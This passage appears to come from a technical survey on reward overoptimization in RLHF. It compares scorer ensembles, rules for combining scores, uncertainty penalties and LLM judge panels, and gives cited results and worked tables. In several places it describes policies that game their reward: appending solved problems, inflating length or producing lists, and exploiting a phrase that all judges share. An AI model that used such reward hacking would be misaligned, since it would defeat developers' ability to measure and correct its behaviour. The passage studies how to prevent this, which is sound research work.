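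Around step 100, the policy trained against the frozen scorer learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, but its responses grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the scorer changed with the policy. In the main experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, using the current policy's self-certainty as the score raised accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on the answer key.

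That comparison lasted only about 150 steps, and Gupta and Joshi report that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs in two other studies. One of these, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), found that every policy-derived reward it tested eventually failed on large training sets, by roughly step 1,000 even with the most stable settings. In one run that rewarded whichever answer the policy gave most often, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

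A small amount of outside evidence can keep a scorer from drifting along with the policy. *JURY-RL* (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's review, rewarded the policy's most common answer only after a formal proof checker confirmed it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way had an average accuracy within 0.2 points of what it reached when trained on the answer key.

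## Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Scorers that make independent mistakes seldom overrate the same bad response, so if only one of them gives a response a high score, that score may be wrong. A developer can therefore train several scorers, freeze them, and combine their scores for each response into one reward. This ensemble needs no new labels during the run, but it can't correct a mistake that all its members make.

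### Rules for combining scores

The usual rules take the mean of the scores, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The table applies them to four invented responses, each rated by five scorers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overrated by one scorer | 0.99, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
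| Bad, overrated by three | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 0.99 five times | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Good, underrated by one | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The mean shrinks a single scorer's mistake without removing it. In the first row, the bad response would still get a higher reward than one that all five scorers rated 0.35. The median ignores one mistaken scorer but fails when three of the five make the same mistake. The minimum works as long as one scorer is right, but one overly harsh scorer can give a good response a low reward. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes disagreement whichever side is right, and in the first row it gives a reward lower than any of the five scores.

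No rule helps in the third row, because an excellent response could get exactly the same scores.

The minimum and the median also require the scorers to share a zero point, because each scalar reward model may have a different constant C(x) for the same prompt. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 11 and 13. The minimums are 3 and 1, so the first model alone determines the ranking. If we subtract 10 from the second model's scores, they become 1 and 3, and both minimums are 1, which correctly shows a tie. The shift doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers. The standard deviation has the same problem as the minimum, since different constants make the scorers appear to disagree.

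Judges that output probabilities have no such constant, but one may be harsher than the rest. The minimum is then mostly that judge's score, so it makes sense to recalibrate each judge before combining their scores. If five calibrated judges differ by chance, the lowest of their scores will usually be too low, so the combined score also needs its own calibration to be read as a probability.

An ensemble combines several estimates of the same quality. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* how adding up rewards for different qualities can fail. If a correct answer earns one point and a short answer earns one point, a short wrong guess earns as much as a long correct solution and is easier to produce. When they trained Qwen3-4B on such a sum, it solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when they rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct.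 Both rewards accurately measured what they were meant to, so checking whether scorers agreed would not have revealed the problem.

### First tests against a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. Most experiments used five reward models with 44 million parameters each. These learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong.

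They compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty:

reward = mean − weight × variance

For best-of-n, they used a weight of 0.5. In the first row of the table above, the variance is 0.10, so this weight would lower the bad response's reward only from 0.36 to 0.31. Their reward models weren't limited to scores between 0 and 1, so their scores could differ by much more.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles reached a gold score about 30% higher than single reward models did on average. The gain was about 75% when some labels in the data were wrong. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty produced no overoptimization in either case, but scoring them by the mean did when some labels were wrong.

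The ensembles were less effective with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a λ of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing the policy's improvement. With a single reward model, preventing it took a λ of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

Larger reward models and more training data also helped, and ensembles added to the gains from both. But the setup leaves out mistakes that human labelers share, such as preferring long answers. All five reward models would learn these mistakes.

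### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data in the same year and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

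The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Policy training increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. The test data therefore did not determine how the models would score the responses that optimization favors.

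Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, including when they were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore suggest that Bai and colleagues' test with two preference models may have understated the exploitation, because both models had the same pretraining data.

They then compared ensembles of five. With best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, the largest reward models gave these win rates against the policy's ordinary responses:

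| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The more cautious rules did slightly better only when the smaller reward models scored the summaries.

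A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data scored the policies. During policy training, its score fell most often with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed, and rarely with ensembles whose members had different seeds. A separate language model, not trained on those data, rated the policy worse after further training in more cases.

#### Errors that every member shared

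Some errors remained even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses were lists, both when the reward came from the ensemble and when it came from any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries became twice as long and contained longer passages copied from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is seldom inconsistent with its source.

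Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles represent uncertainty. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data they may all extend the same pattern, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. The policy can move into that region, where scores are high and disagreement is small.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

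Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove what happens as an ensemble grows. Suppose we draw n reward models independently from the same source, for example by repeating a training run with new seeds, and use their mean as the reward. Let r̄ be the average score over all the models the source could produce. If the rewards are bounded and training reaches the exact optimum with a KL penalty, then as n grows

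true reward from training on the mean of n models → true reward from training on r̄

The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so four times as many models should roughly halve it. The resulting policy is as good as one trained on the true reward if r̄ equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, which requires the models' errors to average out.

Suppose all the models overrate one kind of bad response by 0.3 and each also has its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The root-mean-square error of their average score is 0.42 with one model, 0.33 with five, and 0.30 with an unlimited number. Adding models reduces only the random error, and training amplifies the shared error that remains. With λ = 0.1, the shared error multiplies the odds of the bad response by e³, or about 20, however many models the developer adds.

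The theorem covers only the mean, and the paper does not test ensembles in training, but the result fits the pattern that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share one pretrained model, so their average keeps any mistake that comes from it. Reward models that also differ in their pretraining seed vary more, but their average still keeps mistakes that come from the preference data.

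### Cheaper ensembles

Five scorers take about five times as much computation as one. In the mathematics run described at the start, running five judges one after another would lengthen each training step from about 6 minutes to about 15. Keeping five large models in memory may be a bigger obstacle.

The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three output heads on one language model and used the lowest of their three scores. They trained a policy with 1.3 billion parameters and evaluated it with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Training with three heads produced a gold reward similar to that from three separate reward models, and took less time and memory. Both methods did better than ordinary PPO with one reward model.

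The heads all use the same internal representation, so none of them can use information it leaves out. Ahmed and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to the model's error on summaries. They suggest that the two results differ because the tasks differ.

Low-rank adapters allow the ensemble members to differ more. The developer freezes the language model's weights and trains a small correction to each large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has about 65,000. Each scorer in the ensemble has its own corrections and shares everything else. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a related design, cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted exploitation better than ensembles of heads. The adapters take little storage, but each still requires its own pass through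 the network.

Weight averaging also avoids running several reward models on each response. The developer trains several models and averages their weights into a single network, which scores each response in one pass. But this network gives only one score per response, so it provides no measure of disagreement.

All these savings come from starting with one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on adapters and weight averaging had not covered ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds, the kind that gave the largest gains in their own tests.

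Developers can also vary the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained three scorers with 1.7 billion parameters on different random resamples of the same data. Coste and colleagues had chosen not to give their reward models different portions of the data, because training on less data made each model less accurate.

### Penalizing uncertainty directly

A general way to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n selection. In policy training, the objective becomes

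expected value of [r(x, y) − k × u(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where u(x, y) is the uncertainty about the response's score and k sets the strength of the penalty. Mean minus standard deviation is the case where r is the ensemble's mean, u its standard deviation and k = 1.

The formula for the best policy still applies, with the penalized score r − k × u in place of r. If a bad response's score is 0.2 too high, the penalty cancels that error when the response's uncertainty exceeds the others' by 0.2/k. With GRPO, only differences in uncertainty within a group matter.

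The KL penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely produces, even if the scorer was trained on many like them. The uncertainty penalty instead discourages responses whose scores are uncertain, including ones the reference policy produces often. Some responses with uncertain scores are good, so a large k can also keep the policy from improving.

#### Uncertainty from one reward model

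A developer can estimate u without an ensemble by asking how unusual a response looks to the reward model. The model turns each response into a list of numbers, its last-layer embedding h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. A standard measure of uncertainty for such a sum is

u = √(hᵀM⁻¹h)

The matrix M summarizes which directions the embeddings in the training data covered. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the training data gave M a value of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A response with embedding h = (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with h = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Computing the uncertainty takes one pass through the network and a small calculation.

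The measure grows with distance from the training data even where several reward models would all make the same mistake. But it can only detect differences that the embedding represents, so a fluent false answer will get nearly the same uncertainty as a fluent true one if their embeddings are nearly the same.

#### How strong the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that includes the mean and the minimum as extremes. For n scorers it is

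reward = −λ log[(1/n) × Σ exp(−rᵢ/λ)]

Hahami and colleagues derive this formula by imagining an adversary who can put more weight on the lowest scores but is penalized by λ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The result approaches the mean score as λ grows and the minimum as λ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2λ), which is the variance penalty with a fixed weight. For simplicity, λ here is the same as in the training objective, although they note that it could be different.

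The table applies both versions to the bad response that one of five scorers overrated:

| λ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | −4.6 |

The full formula never goes below the lowest score, 0.2, but the variance version falls far below it when λ is small. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the rest of the distribution from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate is imprecise with five scorers, where its standard error is about 71% of its value.

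The paper includes no experiments, and its fixed penalty weight makes sense only if the spread of the scorers' scores matches their real errors. When five scorers share a mistake, the spread is too small, so the penalty is too small as well.

### Recent results in policy training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) compared several of these methods in the gold-model setup. The baseline was Dr. GRPO with one reward model. The ensemble had three reward models and used a variance penalty. Each member was smaller than the baseline's reward model, so that the total size was about the same. AdvPO estimated uncertainty from last-layer embeddings.

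The table gives win rates against human-written reference responses. The last column is Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO.

| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
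| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model on all four summary tasks. With Pythia 1B, it left the policy worse than before training. On general instructions, where training on one reward model harmed the policy, the ensemble prevented most of the harm but brought little or no improvement. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run.

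This doesn't contradict the results from 2023. Coste and colleagues added four more reward models of the same size, while Ono and colleagues divided a fixed total size among three. Dividing it this way seems to work poorly, at least for summaries. The members' smaller size doesn't fully explain this, however, because larger members did not help with Pythia 1B.

SignCert-PO also uses one reward model. For each response, it asks how much the weights of the model's output layer would have to change before the advantage switched from positive to negative or the reverse. That distance is

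Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the response's embedding from the group's average embedding)

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a response's embedding lies 2 units from the average. An advantage of 0.4 gives Δ = 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the update is half as strong. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.1/2 = 0.05, so the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update.

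SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and added almost nothing to the training time. The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. During training with Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO but fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, under plain Dr. GRPO. With a λ of only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty.

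Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate. A developer without a gold model would have to choose k or ε some other way, for example with labels from an audit.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers who use language models as judges can build an ensemble without training anything, by asking several companies' models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

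The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The survey-statistics formula used earlier for answers within a group gives

effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Agreement was also weak evidence of correctness. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong on 9.1% of pairs, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

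Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason before answering also lowered it, to 1.94. Methods that weight judges by their accuracy or estimate their error rates closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

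The result was similar on RewardBench, which is closer to what a scorer does in training. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones, and the panel chose the better response 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge alone. A developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, but a few hundred labels may help more than eight more judges.

Kohli tested fixed examples, but shared errors may matter more during training. Suppose each of five judges accepts 20% of bad responses and the reward requires all five to accept. If their errors are independent, only 0.03% of bad responses pass. But if one phrase makes all five accept, and 5% of bad responses contain it, at least 5% pass. The policy can then learn to use that phrase more often, so that all five judges accept more of its bad responses.

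Gupta and Joshi describe another method for combining judges, which models the causes of their shared errors. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two short strings that make judges accept bad answers. They report that neither this method nor those in Kohli's study had been tested as a reward in reinforcement learning.
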